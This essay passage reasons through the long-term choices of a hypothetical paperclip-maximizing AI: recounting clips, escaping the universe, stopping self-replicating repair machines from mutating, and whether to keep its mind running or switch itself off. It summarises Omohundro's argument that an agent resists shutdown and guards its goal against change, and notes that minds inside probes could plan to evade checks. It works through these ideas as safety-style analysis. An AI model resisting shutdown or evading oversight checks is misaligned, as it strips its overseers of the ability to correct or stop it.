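A sensor that counts broken clips can wake the mind without identifying the hazard. Suppose it monitors a sample in which the agent's physics predicts 100 failures a century, and sounds an alarm if it counts 150. Chance alone would set it off about once in 500,000 centuries. Anything that pushed failures well above 150 a century would wake the mind within a century. A larger sample would reveal smaller changes. The sensor has to test each clip's metal as well as its shape.

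A running mind has an advantage over a sleeping one only if it is close to the problem and the damage spreads before a sleeper could wake. Some damage would spread that fast, though even a running mind couldn't stop vacuum decay. A message takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster, so a central mind would hear of many problems far too late, and local machines would have to deal with them whether or not it was awake.

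A rival is a better reason to stay awake, because it can study the alarm and find a way around it. Sandberg and colleagues warn that waiting at home is risky if other civilizations are expanding. They add that cosmic expansion makes the empty space around each cluster grow exponentially. After about 120 billion years, no outsider could cross it. New life inside the cluster would have little to grow from, since the agent would already have turned the planets into clips. Rivals are therefore a reason to stay awake for about 120 billion years, but a weak one after that.

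### Counting and recounting

The agent could also keep thinking because it is never certain it has succeeded. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers an AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable agent "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed", so it expects to gain more by counting the clips again than by halting. It might keep building machinery for recounting without limit. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, describes the same problem with a goal of ten clips.

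This argument works because, once the agent has probably made its million clips, it has no other use for its material. Even a 10^-50 chance of finding a mistake therefore makes another check worthwhile. A maximizer always has another use for the material, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has made an error that would ruin its whole stock, and that each check has a 90 percent chance of finding any error the earlier ones missed. The first check saves an expected 0.9 percent of the stock, the second 0.09 percent, and so on. With a stock of 4 × 10^45 clips, the 35th check saves an expected 3.6 billion clips and the 36th saves 360 million. If each check uses up a billion clips, the agent should stop after 35. If each used up a thousandth as many, only three more checks would be justified.

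Real checks would lose their value sooner, because they can share a flaw. If every check uses the same mistaken definition of a paperclip, repeating them won't reveal the mistake. More thought might, but the agent should do that thinking before conversion, when it can correct the definition without rebuilding everything. Clips also break, so the agent would have to keep inspecting them, but it could do that by following a fixed rule.

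Participants in *Superintelligence 12* suggested building a stopping point into the goal, such as a limit on energy or permission to stop at 95 percent certainty. A maximizer would stop checking even without these, because additional clips would eventually be worth more to it than additional certainty.

### Looking for a way out of the universe

The agent could look for a way to survive the end of the universe instead of protecting its clips until then. An online essay lists dozens of ideas, ranging from speculative physics to science fiction, such as creating a new universe and moving into it, or sending a tiny package of data through a wormhole. The essay argues that the reward could be so large that even a small chance of success might justify a huge effort. It compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a possible infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God.

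For an agent that maximizes expected object-years, this argument for keeping a mind is far stronger than any other. Suppose an escape would multiply the total by 10^20, and that research using 1 percent of the agent's matter has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. The expected gain is 100 million times what the agent would otherwise achieve.

However, nobody knows the chance of success. If it is 10^-40 instead of 10^-12, the expected gain is far smaller than what the maximizer gives up by trying, and no evidence favours either figure. If the possible gain is infinite, any plan with some chance of achieving it has an infinite expected value, so switching off and hoping for a lucky accident would look as good as a trillion years of research.

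Whether the agent would try to leave the universe also depends on how its goal is worded. LessWrong's definition counts clips "over the lifetime of the universe". Read literally, this excludes clips in another universe, so the agent would have a reason to prolong this one but no reason to leave it.

Even if clips elsewhere do count, the agent should do most of the research early. The essay recommends choosing between escape and ordinary use of the universe before sending out probes, since probes travelling near the speed of light would be hard to reprogram. It adds that detecting small changes in dark energy might take billions of years. Once other galaxies have disappeared from view, the agent will lose its main way of measuring the expansion. Very large particle accelerators would also need matter and fuel that the agent hadn't yet turned into clips.

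Some of these experiments might be dangerous. The essay warns that a collider could set off vacuum decay, and an agent that bet on escape would have to include that risk in h. I think the possibility of escape justifies a long period of research before the agent commits its last raw material, but it doesn't justify running a mind forever after it has stopped receiving new evidence.

### Machines that stop making paperclips

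Repair machines have to be replaced when they wear out, and Arun argues that copying them would introduce mutations. Without a central authority to enforce the goal, machines that put more effort into copying themselves and less into making clips would leave more descendants, and clip-making would become vestigial. Even under a central authority, some rogue machines might survive by becoming harder to catch. Arun compares them to viruses, which may have begun as pieces of genetic material that escaped from cells.

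Even a very small advantage in reproduction would let rogue machines catch up with the rest. Suppose one machine in a trillion is a rogue, and rogues multiply 1 percent faster per generation than the others. They would equal the others in number after about 2,800 generations. If machines last a billion years, that would take 2.8 trillion years, a short time compared with the 10^19 years that galaxies last.

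An older version of this dispute concerns probes that explore the galaxy by copying themselves. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that a mutant might turn the galaxy into probes. The physicist Frank Tipler had already proposed that designers could make any mutant stillborn. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends Tipler's answer and suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. He adds that exploring the galaxy would take about 10^11 copies, far fewer than the roughly 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

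The comparison with cells is less reassuring for upkeep, because copying continues after the galaxy is full. Replacing 10^11 machines every billion years for 10^19 years takes 10^21 copies, as many as the cell divisions in 100,000 human lives. Protection no better than a body's would certainly fail. A 256-bit checksum is far better, since the chance that any of 10^21 damaged files would pass is about 10^-56.

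A checksum protects only the instructions. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) points out that machines also cut, weigh and solder with limited accuracy. A slightly inaccurate machine may build a less accurate one, and so on, "without a single bit being changed" in the software.

Whether these errors build up depends on how much of its own error each machine passes on. Suppose each generation adds a new error of one micrometre. If machines pass on half of their own error, the total settles at two micrometres. If they pass on 110 percent, it reaches 14 centimetres after 100 generations. With accurate instruments and a fixed rule, the agent can prevent this by having each machine measure its work against something that doesn't drift, such as the spacing of atoms in a pure crystal.

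The checks also have to be strict. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that recognize their own kind even after a small mutation. It warns that if the same system controls what a probe consumes and what it recognizes, one mutation might affect both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The maximizer should keep the two systems separate and compare every new machine with the original design, because comparing it only with its parent would let small changes add up.

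Wiley also expects advanced probes to be intelligent enough to recognize a dangerously abnormal copy. That would help catch faults that no test covered, but it would put a mind in every probe. If one of those minds went wrong, it could plan ways to evade the checks.

### The case for switching off

The reasons to keep a mind awake, or to keep one at all, mostly weaken with time. Supernovae stop, rivals move out of reach, and there is less in the sky to measure.

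The agent can also make its plan once, in advance. It can work out a response to each known hazard, test it while fuel is plentiful, and send copies to every group of galaxies before they lose contact. If it later reconsidered the plan with the same evidence, it should reach the same answer unless it had made a mistake on one of the two occasions.

A running mind is a possible source of damage. A repair machine can compare a fixed rule with a stored original bit by bit and undo any change. But a mind is supposed to change as it learns, and a checksum can't distinguish a new idea from a fault. Fault-tolerant constructions could protect a mind's hardware from random errors, but the hardware would still carry out a bad decision as reliably as a good one.

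Suppose, for illustration, that the mind makes a disastrous decision once in 10^15 years of running, on average. Over 10^19 years, it would be expected to make about 10,000 such decisions, any of which could destroy everything. If it runs for only a millionth of that time, the risk falls to about 1 percent. A mind that is too dangerous to run continuously could therefore still be worth keeping, if it had more than a 1 percent chance of saving the stock from something else.

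A maximizer would guard against some of these failures. Omohundro calls the utility function, which defines an agent's goal, the agent's most precious part. According to LessWrong, a maximizer wouldn't choose to replace its own goal, because that would lead to fewer clips. But it could keep its goal and still misjudge a repair. It could reduce this danger by first trying every new procedure on a small batch of clips and using a fixed rule to judge whether the trial had worked.

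Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while unplugged. He adds that even an agent with many copies would want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. After conversion, however, the same reasoning could lead the paperclip maximizer to favour shutdown. It can check a simple repair rule line by line, so it may trust the rule more than its own future decisions.

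### Running, sleeping or gone

The table compares a mind that always runs, a mind that sleeps until an alarm wakes it, and a fixed rule with no mind. All three use the same machines for routine repairs. The energy figures are for a 20-watt mind over 10^34 years, and the sleeping mind is awake for 1,000 years in every billion.

| | Always running | Sleeping | Fixed rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage on the original list | Handles it | Handles it | Handles it |
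| Slow damage nobody foresaw | Can devise a remedy | Can devise a remedy if the alarm works | Fails unless an existing response happens to help |
| Fast damage nobody foresaw | Might act in time if nearby | Probably wakes too late | Probably fails |
| An intelligent rival | Can adapt | Can adapt if it wakes in time | Can't adapt |
| Hydrogen used for thinking | Four times the mass of Jupiter | A tenth of the mass of the Moon | None |
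| Main weakness | Has the most time to make a disastrous mistake | Depends on the alarm and the stored mind | Depends on a complete list of hazards |

For an agent that counts object-years and keeps its clips together, sleeping looks like the best choice once rivals are out of reach. Even if the stored mind took up 10^17 bits, more than common estimates of a human brain's capacity, 50 copies at a million atoms per bit would weigh only about half a kilogram. The agent wouldn't need to keep a computer ready, because the alarm could start a fixed-rule factory that built one from spare parts and melted clips.

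Even the archive would eventually be worth more as clips. Suppose the mind has a one-in-a-million chance of ever saving the remaining stock. The half-kilogram archive could be made into 500 clips, so it is worth keeping only while more than 500 million clips remain. If protons decay and the agent keeps merging worn clips, a stock of 4 × 10^45 would shrink to 500 million after about 85 proton lifetimes, and the repair machines could then melt down the archive to make 500 more.
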